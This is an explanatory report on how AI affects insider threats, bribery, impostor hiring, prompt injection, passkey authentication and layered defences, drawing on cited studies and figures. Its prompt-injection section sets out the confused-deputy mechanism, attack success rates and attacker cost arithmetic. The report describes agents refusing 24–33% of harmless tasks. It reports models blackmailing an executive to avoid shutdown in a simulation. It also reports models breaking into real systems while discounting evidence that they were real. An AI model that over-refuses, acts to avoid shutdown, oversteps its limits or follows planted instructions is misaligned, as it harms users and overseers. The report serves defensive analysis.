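Stricter refusals also get in the way of honest users. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, Claude Opus 5 rarely carried out harmful actions but also stopped on 24% to 33% of harmless tasks. Open models and other widely used ones completed at least 92% of the harmless tasks but also carried out the harmful action in 71% to 92% of the harmful ones. Letting those models reason before acting reduced the harmful share to between 18% and 52%. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer agents that will break the law for them, so they want the law to require agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal orders.

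Providers can also watch for misuse, and Anthropic has banned accounts after detecting it. But a provider that sees a request for an invoice usually can't tell whether anyone delivered the goods. The employer can check more easily because it has the delivery records. An insider who runs an open model on a private computer avoids the provider's monitoring.

Köbis and colleagues point out that agents may also leave more evidence than human accomplices do. An agent on the employer's system may record every request and every file it opened, while a spoken conversation leaves no transcript. Courts can order companies to preserve chat logs. However, OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's temporary chats after thirty days, and someone with a private model can delete everything. Logs are therefore a risk mainly for insiders who use the firm's own agents, and only if somebody reads them.

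### When an agent hires people

An AI agent can pay a person to do physical tasks it can't do itself. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines 303 jobs on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. About a third of the jobs were posted through software connections rather than the web page, though a person may have been behind some of those. The median pay was $25 per worker. One job offered $60 an hour to impersonate a software engineer in interviews and daily meetings. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which the researchers compare to recruiting money mules.

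The workers see only their own task, and can't reliably tell whether a person or a program is hiring them. Someone who doesn't know they are helping with a fraud will work for an ordinary fee, while an accomplice who knows will want a large share because of the risk of prison. So far there is more evidence that such jobs are posted than that they get done, since employers had filled only about 2% of the places on offer. Simple screening could also remove many of the worst jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flagged 52 jobs, only one of them harmless.

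In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) asks who would be guilty under UK law if an AI agent split a crime into such jobs. Courts have long dealt with people who commit crimes by using someone who doesn't know what they are part of. The law calls the person used an *innocent agent*. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. Only the husband was guilty of murder.

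Krook applies the same rule to a user who has an AI agent organise a bank robbery. The agent might hire one person to rent a van and another to drive it. Both are innocent if they know nothing of the robbery, but a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance. The user is guilty because they intended the robbery, even if other people carried out every step.

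Krook suggests that if the agent commits a worse crime of the same kind, a user who foresaw this possibility is guilty. That was the law until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intent.

It is harder to hold anyone responsible when nobody ordered a crime. In another of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people to run the company and its meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers may not have known about it. The law doesn't treat software as capable of a guilty mind. Across five scenarios with four parties each, Krook finds only one of the 20 parties clearly liable, a person who deliberately uses an agent for fraud. That count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the 20 are the AI agents themselves, which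 no court could punish anyway. It also gives rare and common situations equal weight.

If the user is anonymous, a hired worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to pursue that worker. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a similar outcome after a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

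A manager who sets a profit target and never asks how the agent met it is like the user with the pyramid scheme. Prosecutors could argue wilful ignorance, but they would have to prove what the manager suspected. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they would be guilty whatever they intended. As more people learn that agents break rules to reach a goal, such a law would make it harder for managers to escape punishment by leaving the method to the agent.

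## Has it become cheaper for outsiders to get help from inside an organisation?

An outsider who wants help from inside an organisation can bribe an employee, get an impostor hired, or trick an AI agent that the organisation uses. There is no good evidence that bribes have become cheaper. AI has made it much easier to apply for jobs under false names, though impostors still need human helpers. An attacker doesn't need to bribe an AI agent, and may be able to redirect it with a single message.

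### What a bribe costs

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that hackers had bribed customer support staff for customer data. The breach was later found to affect more than 69,000 customers. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, report that the staff worked in India for a contractor, TaskUs, and earned $500 to $700 a month. Criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. The data didn't give them access to Coinbase's own vaults. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the hackers demanded, and estimated the total cost of the breach at $180 million to $400 million.

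*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a customers' lawsuit alleging that the hackers paid $200, about a third of a month's wages, for each photo of a customer's account. One employee allegedly took as many as 200 photos a day and had data on more than 10,000 customers on a phone. At one customer per photo, the hackers would have paid more than $2 million for that data. This seems a lot to pay someone who earns about $600 a month, so the price or the count may be wrong. TaskUs disputes the claims and says it found only two employees who stole data.

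Other insiders have sold access for much less than it was worth to the thieves. An employee of a Brazilian software company told police he had sold his login for about $2,700, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. The buyers used it to help steal more than $100 million through the country's instant payment system. In November 2025 a hacking group posted screenshots from inside the security company CrowdStrike. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the hackers said they had agreed to pay an employee $25,000 for access to the network. CrowdStrike had already dismissed the employee and said the hackers never got into its systems, according to Paganini's *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (2025).

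The biggest offer went to Tidy, a BBC journalist. *You'll never need to work again* describes a message he received in July 2025 from someone claiming to recruit for the ransomware gang Medusa. The recruiter offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, then raised the offer to 25%. The recruiter said the gang expected to demand tens of millions of dollars, and proposed a deposit of half a bitcoin, about $55,000, to show that the gang would pay.

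The penalty in the earlier fraud example was equivalent to a $150,000 loss for the person facing it. If these bribes carried the same penalty, $2,700 would cover the risk only if the chance of being punished was below 1.8%. A $25,000 bribe would cover it up to about 17%, and a $55,000 bribe up to about 37%. The Brazilian worker must have thought that police were very unlikely to catch him, or not thought much about the risk.

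Medusa's recruiter risked much less than an employee who tries to recruit a colleague. Tidy told his editors, and the BBC cut off his access as a precaution, but he never learned who had written to him. The recruiter had also chosen badly, since Tidy had no high-level access to BBC systems, but the gang lost only the few days it had spent messaging him.

### Is the price of insiders falling?

Criminals now advertise for insiders. ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations* cites offers of $3,000 to $15,000 for access or data from cryptocurrency exchanges, banks and cloud providers. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* (2026) gives a wider range of prices, from a few hundred dollars for a government-linked platform login to $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. Some buyers pay referral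 bonuses. Brokers also offer escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part.

The number of advertisements doesn't show rapid growth. Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report* (2026) counts 927 unique posts in October 2026, up 8.2% from September. That is about 30 a day, compared with Flashpoint's average of about 34 a day for the year to July, as reported in TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026). In July, insiders selling their own access wrote 75% of the posts, so a buyer often doesn't need to persuade anyone. But Flashpoint, which sells monitoring of the forums where these posts appear, could not verify the offers. Nobody seems to have tracked the price of the same service over several years.

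AI may raise the bribes that insiders are offered. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* finds that buyers most value employees who can approve transactions, restore accounts or bypass fraud controls. AI labour can't supply that authority. If a theft would bring in $100,000 and the rest of the work costs $60,000, the thief can afford a bribe of up to $40,000. If AI agents cut the cost of that work to $10,000, the thief can afford up to $90,000. But agents that are good at breaking in may let attackers do without a bribed employee, which would lower demand. The advertised prices don't show which effect is stronger.

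### Impostors on the payroll

For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and taken their wages. *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (Markovic, 2026) describes an American indictment that covers more than 70 companies and about $3 million between 2019 and July 2025, or roughly $43,000 per company. Unlike bribing an employee, placing an impostor earns the outsider money, because the victim pays the salary. Some of the workers also copied sensitive data, and in isolated cases they tried to extort its owners.

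AI has reduced the work at almost every stage of getting and keeping these jobs. CrowdStrike research reported by Fortune (2025) found that the North Koreans used AI to forge thousands of identities, alter photos and keep track of applications. Once hired, they used chatbots to write to colleagues and to hold down several jobs at once. CrowdStrike thinks they very likely also used live deepfakes, which change a person's face on video, to let one operator interview for the same job under several names. If each interview had an independent 10% chance of success, five interviews would raise the chance of getting the job to 41%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same person answers the questions each time.

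Fortune reports that CrowdStrike counted a 220% rise in these intrusions over 12 months. Job applications may have become easier to produce, investigators may have become better at spotting impostors, or both.

The scheme still depends on people in the country where the job is. AI can help to forge identity documents, but somebody there has to receive the employer's laptop and keep it running so that the worker abroad can use it. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and switching devices. CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI, says that the helpers also get impostors past location and identity checks.

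The FBI says the North Koreans increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera and take part in interviews, so deepfakes haven't replaced human stand-ins. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes interviews in which an accomplice sits in front of the camera while the real worker handles the technical discussion by phone or chat. Meeting a candidate in person is safer but not foolproof. Pindrop (2026), a company that sells identity checks, notes that agencies from 11 countries warned in July that a stand-in might come to the meeting.

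These helpers risk years in prison. HR Dive reports that American courts sentenced two of them to 108 and 92 months for a scheme involving more than 100 employers. AI has made this targeted attack cheaper but not scalable. Its cost still grows with the number of jobs, because each new job needs a laptop, an address and usually a real person's identity.

### The confused deputy

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no login and doesn't have to find an employee who is greedy, poor or angry enough to help.

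The weakness is older than AI. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write in a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where the compiler saved some of its output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for them.

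An AI agent that handles a manager's email can be tricked into acting on a stranger's instructions. It reads the stranger's message while holding the manager's permissions, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the manager's instructions from text that merely looks like instructions. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) compares this with deceiving a colleague, which companies recognise as an attack and train staff to resist. With an agent, anyone who can influence what it reads can try to steer it.

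A message that gets one firm's AI agent to help an attacker may also work at other firms, because many firms run agents on the same few models. An attacker who relies on bribery has to bribe a new employee at each firm. Florêncio and Herley found that a bad habit is dangerous when many people share it, and a weakness in a popular model is dangerous for the same reason.

### How often does prompt injection work?

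Success rates vary greatly with the model and its defences. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. By November, with Claude Opus 4.5 and new protections, it had cut the rate to about 1% against an attacker that adapted its attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 agents 1.8 million times. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. These models are a year or more old, and newer ones may resist better.

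Even a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt. If a message costs a hundredth of a cent, each success costs one cent on average. A model that is ten times harder to fool raises that to ten cents, which wouldn't deter someone who expected to steal $1,000. The model's resistance by itself therefore adds little to the cost, though the attacker still has to reach an agent with valuable permissions, avoid filters and get the money out.

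Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore concentrates on what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. An agent with no means of sending messages outside the company can't leak documents that way, whatever an attacker writes. Muruaga defines an agent's scope as

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions that it may not take. When one agent hands a task to another, the system combines the limits on both:

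S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it is bound by every prohibition in either one. Authority can therefore shrink but not grow as work passes down the chain.

The list of forbidden combinations catches misuse that ordinary access control misses because it checks each request separately. An assistant may have good reasons to read confidential files and to email customers, but by doing one after the other it can send the files to a thief without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system records what the agent has already done and blocks the second step. The check runs outside the model, so an attacker can't get around it by manipulating the model.

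Muruaga tested the system by assuming that the attack had already succeeded and inserting the harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. The system reduced data leaks from between 75% and 100% of cases, across four settings, to zero. Another check, on whether each action fits the task the user declared, cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The restrictions also made the agents less useful for honest work, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

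The zero result depends on someone having listed every dangerous combination in advance. The system also doesn't check the details of a permitted action. If an agent's job is to pay suppliers, a planted message could still give it the wrong account number.

Making an attack less likely to succeed hinders an attacker far less than making it impossible. Suppose that 1% of messages take over an agent and that 12.1% of takeovers lead to successful manipulation. About one message in 830 then works, and at a hundredth of a cent per message, each success costs about eight cents. These figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, a success would cost only about $8. An attacker who wants to leak documents gets nothing, no matter how many messages they send, as long as the block on leaking holds.

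### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

An AI agent can also harm an organisation when no outsider is involved. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in simulated companies. In one scenario, the agent read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the agent few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use.

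In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The models acted more like a reckless contractor than a corrupt employee, so looking for signs of greed or resentment would not have helped to predict what they did.

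### Personnel security for AI

Organisations already have ways to manage people they trust with access, and Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that some of these would work for AI. Martin once led the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

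AI systems can also resemble human insiders in how they become threats and gain access. Some human insiders join with bad intentions, but most turn bad later. An AI system may arrive with a flaw from its training, or change after deployment because of new data, altered instructions or an attacker's message. Employees often keep old access rights when they change jobs, and an agent can accumulate permissions in the same way.

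Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into checks before an organisation trusts someone, checks afterwards, and the management and culture that support both. Before deploying an AI model, a firm could test its honesty and read its developer's documentation, much as it would interview an applicant and read their CV. An official body could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. After deployment, the firm could monitor the model for unusual behaviour and have models from other companies check its work, as human colleagues check each other's.

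AI models are easier to test than people. A firm can put a model through thousands of temptations in an afternoon, which no employer could do with a job applicant. However, the results may not hold for the developer's next model, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Martin and Mercer also admit that many personnel practices have little evidence behind them even for humans, so showing that a practice can be adapted to AI doesn't show that it will work.

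The analogy is weakest for punishment, because an agent has no salary to lose and no court can jail it. Martin and Mercer list accountability as an unresolved difference, and they aim instead to deter the outsiders who might insert or manipulate an agent. That is a weak substitute when the outsider is anonymous and on the internet, because police can seldom reach such people.

Dykstra points out that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and disciplined, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has decided in advance who will be. A named manager who answers for an agent's actions could lose their job over them, so they have a reason to restrict its permissions and read its logs. Punishing that manager won't fix the agent, however. A firm that dismisses a bribed clerk may well hire an honest replacement, but a message that manipulated an agent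 will also work on a new copy of the same model.

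## Does strong authentication still keep attackers out?

Many intruders get in by logging in as somebody else. Koch cites CrowdStrike's finding that 81% of intrusions carried out by hand involved no malware. Most attempts to take over accounts are also crude. According to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, more than 97% of the account attacks that Microsoft saw targeted passwords. Cheap AI labour helps these attackers only if more work can defeat the login check.

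### How a passkey differs from a password

A password works for anyone who knows it. An attacker can guess it, buy it after an earlier breach, or email its owner a link to a fake login page. Each of these takes effort, as does finding the answer to a security question.

If a site requires a one-time code from a text message or an app, a stolen password isn't enough to log in. But someone who types a password into a fake page will often type in the code too, and the attacker can pass it to the real site before it expires. A person or program has to do this while the victim is logging in, so codes still stop attackers who only try stolen passwords in bulk.

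*Phishing-resistant authentication* is login with a cryptographic key tied to the genuine site, so that a fake site gains nothing it can reuse. The key may be a *passkey* on a phone or computer, or it may sit in a separate hardware key, also called a security key. Login works like this:

1. When the user enrols, the device creates a pair of keys for that site. The site gets the public key, and the device keeps the private one.
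2. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which web address it is really connected to, and the user approves the login, usually with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key for that site.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

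A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key for it and signs nothing. Even a user who is fooled has no secret to type in. An attacker can't reuse an old signature because each login has a new challenge. A thief who breaks into the real site finds only public keys.

The attacker could try to work out the private key from the public one. With a common type of key, this takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second. This protection also depends on how much work an attack takes, but with a million times as much computing power, the attack would still take 10¹³ years. Sending more phishing messages, or better ones, wouldn't help the attacker break the key, although a mathematical shortcut or a large quantum computer could.

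### Evidence from Google and Microsoft

The most detailed field data are from 2018. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) matched records of stolen credentials with Google logins. They identified more than 350,000 attempted hijackings in which Google had asked for extra proof of identity, and measured how often the attacker failed to provide it. Nearly all the attempts came from bots or bulk phishing. Only 453 of the identity checks involved targeted attackers, who tried to get into 214 accounts.

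| Extra check | Bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of last login | 100% (±28 points) | 10% | No figure |
| Known phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Security question | No figure | 93% | No figure |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of two attempts |

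Text-message codes failed to stop 4% of bulk phishing attempts and 24% of targeted ones. Prompts failed to stop 1% and 10%, respectively. Doerfler and colleagues think targeted attackers did better because they had better tools and more time for each victim. If AI agents let attackers give every victim that much attention, bulk phishing may succeed at about the targeted rate.

Security questions worked surprisingly well against phishers, who answered them wrong 78% of the time. The researchers infer that the victims couldn't remember the right answers when the fake page asked for them. Legitimate users got their own questions wrong 22% of the time.

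Google's *New research* (2019) reports that no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper has only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys and the margin of error allows for failures in a quarter of cases. The case for keys therefore depends mainly on how they work.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft's business accounts between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious logins, and from the results the researchers estimated that attackers had taken over 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor login and 1.0071% of accounts without it. The rate was 99.2% lower with multi-factor login, though firms that require it are probably more careful in other ways too.

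A second test largely avoids this problem. It covered 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login where an attacker definitely had the password and tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text messages failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app just under 1%. The study has no separate result for passkeys or hardware keys.

### What AI does to phishing

In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, an AI system researched volunteers online and wrote each of them a personalized phishing email. Of these volunteers, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. The experiment had only 101 participants across four groups, too few to detect small differences between the AI and the experts. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone gave away their password. In a 2025 Reuters test,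 about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to the price of an account. Suppose that researching a person and writing the email takes 20,000 tokens, which would cost 16 cents at o3's output price of $8 per million. Suppose also that 54% of people click, that half of those enter their password, and that a text-message code stops 76% of the attacks that get that far. The attacker then gets into 6.5% of accounts:

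0.54 × 0.5 × 0.24 ≈ 0.065

$0.16 ÷ 0.065 ≈ $2.50 per account

With an 11% click rate, the cost is about $12. In 2019, according to Google, hired hackers charged about $750 to break into a single account, often sent follow-up messages for a month or more, and threatened only about one user in a million. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the $750 includes the hackers' profit and other expenses, while the $12 leaves out the fake site and the work of avoiding spam filters. But the gap is wide enough that tailored attacks could become worthwhile against far more people.

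If a passkey is the only way into the account, the last factor in the multiplication is zero, so the attack is unprofitable at any click rate or token price.

### Most logins still don't use a key

UK losses from hacked email and social media accounts rose from £1.2 million to £6.3 million in 2025/26, while reports rose 34%, according to *Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits* (Muncaster, 2026). The average loss per report therefore almost quadrupled. One of the most common ways to make money from these accounts is to impersonate the owner to family and friends, as in the "stuck in London" scam, and an AI agent could now hold those conversations for the thief. The figures don't show whether AI caused the rise in losses.

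The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers, 75% had enabled at least one, but only 49% used them regularly where they could. Use was lower in login records the FIDO Alliance reported in October 2025, where 36% of accounts at a group of large services had a passkey and 26% of logins used one. A year later, Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, found that passkeys accounted for less than 30% of logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking.

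*The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password.

A passkey doesn't help much if the password still works, because an attacker can ask the user for the password instead. The UK government is offering passkeys as an alternative to passwords to more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). The FIDO Alliance found that 68% of organisations had introduced passkeys for staff logins or were doing so, but that figure doesn't show how many had switched passwords off.

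### Getting in without the key

Attackers look for the easiest check available. In the Google study, phishers asked for a text-message code tried to switch to a different check 38% of the time, compared with 1% when Google asked only for the place of the last login. Google didn't let anyone who had failed a stronger check try a weaker type, but many organisations do, because people lose their phones.

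Account recovery is the most common fallback. If a code sent to a backup email address can reset an account, anyone who controls that address can take over the account. Phishers passed 8% of these checks, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some had already broken into the backup account. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses account access graphs to map every route into an account, including any recovery routes that are weaker than the main login.

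The safety of many passkeys also depends on how an Apple or Google account handles recovery, because they synchronise between devices through that account. In Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft*, Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, says that the only way to get someone's private key is to physically take their device, which an attacker can do only one victim at a time. This is true of a key that never leaves the device, but not necessarily of one that synchronises.

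At work, the fallback is often a call to the help desk. The caller claims to be an employee with a new phone, and the operator asks a few questions and resets the login. Clorox alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that intruders got into its network through such a call in 2023, because its contractor Cognizant reset passwords without checking who was calling. Clorox put the damage at $380 million. Cognizant says it was not responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity.

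The alleged Clorox calls required a confident caller but no AI. A more careful help desk asks for details such as a staff number or a manager's name, but an AI agent can collect many of these with little effort. Koch expects AI to help with such calls because reset procedures consist largely of scripts and conversation.

Attackers can also use software to imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so an impostor no longer needs to have roughly the right age, sex and accent. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. This makes it unreliable to identify callers by their voice, as a finance clerk who knows the director might do. Voice cloning matters less at a large help desk, where operators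 have never heard most of the staff speak. The bigger change there is that an attacker could use software to make hundreds of calls, and would succeed if just one operator was careless.

A help desk can verify a caller's identity outside the original conversation by calling back on a number already on file, asking the employee's manager to confirm through a separate channel, or requiring an in-person visit. An impostor then has to control a phone, deceive a second person, or show up. These checks are weaker than a passkey, but an impostor can't get around them by using a better script or a more convincing voice on the first call.

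Attackers can also get in through enrolment, by registering a new key instead of stealing the old one. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes attackers who sent people fake requests to set up a passkey. People who followed the instructions authorised the attackers' access, and the attackers then registered their own login methods. The cryptography worked as designed, but it now secured the attackers' access. Requiring an existing key to approve every new one would block this, except for users who have lost their only key and must go through recovery.

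After login, a site gives the browser a temporary token so the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as the user until it expires, and malware on the user's computer can copy it however strong the login was. Searching a computer for useful credentials used to take a person some time, but Microsoft (2026) describes malware that took over AI tools already installed on victims' machines and used them to search. The malware leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. Shorter sessions give an attacker less time to use a stolen token, and tying the token to the device can make a copy useless elsewhere.

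Authorised users remain the hardest threat for strong authentication to stop. White (2026) notes in *Authentication does not equal authorization* that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended. A hardware key might have made it harder for the Brazilian software worker to sell his login, since he would have had to hand over the device or stay involved. It would not have stopped the support staff who allegedly photographed Coinbase customers' records, and it would not stop an impostor who gets hired, because the employer would give them a key.

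### Locking out the owner

Strict login checks also keep out some of the people they are meant to protect. In Google's experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. Across all the checks, 52% of legitimate users failed at first. About 97% of all these users got in soon afterwards, slightly more than the 96% who get in with a password alone, but the remaining 3% would be 30,000 people in every million.

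Passkeys make logging in easier for people who have them. In the FIDO Alliance's 2025 data, 93% of passkey logins succeed, compared with 63% for other methods, and they take 8.5 seconds on average instead of 31.2. But people who have set up a passkey probably own a recent device and are comfortable with it. The averages are weak evidence of how well passkeys would work for someone who shares a phone, can't afford a new one or relies on a relative to log in.

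These people need account recovery most, and doing it well is expensive. If 1% of GOV.UK One Login's 23 million users lost access in a year, restoring it through ten-minute phone calls would take about 38,000 hours of staff time. Hour-long appointments in person would take 230,000 hours. Phone calls are cheaper, but AI is making it easier for attackers to pass a check by phone. Abolishing recovery would stop attackers from exploiting it, but would also lock out everyone who has lost a phone.

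### Identity credentials for AI agents

AI agents log in to systems too, and many use an API key, which a thief can copy and reuse like a password. If an agent instead proves its identity with a private key that never leaves secure hardware, a thief can't simply copy the key and use it elsewhere. Microsoft also recommends giving each agent its own identity, rather than an employee's, and naming a human sponsor for it.

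Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a broader scheme for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Agents would carry lasting, cryptographically verifiable identifiers, so operators could recognise an agent and link its activity across organisations. The scheme is mainly meant for detection, since operators have almost no records of what agents do on their systems.

A criminal has no reason to give an agent such an identifier. The agent can pose as a person or ordinary software, so the scheme can keep it out only where the operator rejects all traffic without a valid credential. A water utility can do this for its control system, but a public website can't. Registration must also be hard to fake, or attackers will enrol thousands of agents under false names, much as the North Koreans used AI to forge identities for job applications.

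An identifier also doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has its valid credential. In Microsoft's data on attacks against AI systems in its cloud, about 10% of the activity was abuse of identities and credentials, while 52% was planting malicious links. Once an attacker has fooled an agent, the credential mainly helps investigators identify which agent acted and which manager was supposed to be watching it.

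## Can layered defences withstand a great many varied attempts?

Most organisations practise *defence in depth*, which means using several defences so that an attacker must get past all of them without being noticed. A company might filter its email, check logins, limit what each account can open, and run software that looks for unusual activity. Each of these sometimes fails, but the company is safe as long as they don't all fail in the same attack.

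### Why a million worms count as one attempt

Attackers could make huge numbers of attempts long before AI. A company may face a million copies of the same *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. But every copy does the same thing, so an update that stops one copy stops them all. If the company hasn't installed the update, the first copy gets in and the rest make little difference.

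AI agents could each try something different, so a defence that stops one may not stop the next. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how much this matters. Lohn is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and released the first version of the paper in 2025. Suppose that there are n defences, that each fails with probability p, and that attackers make N independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt gets past everything is

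L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If three layers each fail 10% of the time, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Adding three more layers of the same quality cuts that chance to 0.1%, and attackers would need a million attempts to bring it back to 63%. Each new layer multiplies the number of attempts they need by ten, so that number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

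Weaker layers help less. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten of them hold the risk from five attempts to about 0.1%. Holding it there against five million attempts would take 27 layers. Lohn calls such increases relatively small but also notes that each defence may slow work down, annoy users or cost money, and 17 extra layers could do a lot of all three. (One sentence in the paper says that more aggressive alert thresholds would increase p. Since p is the chance that a defence fails, they would lower it.)

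The formula may also overstate the threat, because agents that run on the same few models will probably try many of the same attacks. A thousand such agents could amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

### Slowing attackers down

Defences can also work without stopping anyone, if they delay an attacker long enough for somebody to notice. Let λ be the rate at which defenders notice an intruder and τ the time an intruder needs to get past one layer. The chance of getting past all n layers unnoticed is

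e^(−λτn)

When λτ is 1, an intruder has a 37% chance of passing each layer unnoticed. Keeping the risk of a breach below one in 1,000 then requires 21 layers against a million attackers and 35 against a trillion.

If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, λτ stays the same, although attackers can fit more attempts into a year. If only the attackers speed up, the defence weakens quickly. At twice the speed, about 28 of the million attackers would get past the 21 layers. Lohn gives some reasons to doubt that attackers will pull ahead. Software already scans networks automatically, somebody still has to read a phishing email before it can work, and stolen files can't travel faster than the connection allows. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often go slowly anyway, to avoid setting off alerts.

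### Attackers who learn

In the third version of the model, a layer stays open to an attacker who has found a way past it. This lasts until defenders notice the attacker and repair everything that the attacker broke. Getting past a layer takes (1 − p)/p failed tries on average. If u is the chance that a failed try goes unnoticed and A is the number of attackers, Lohn's formula for the risk of a breach is

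L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))ᴬ

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 tries to break, so 19 tries fail, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each failure. An attacker therefore has to make 15 × 19 = 285 failed tries without being noticed. The chance of that is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million, so the risk that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is 4.4%. A criminal who comes back after getting caught counts as another attacker, so 1,000 criminals who try 100 times each pose the same risk.

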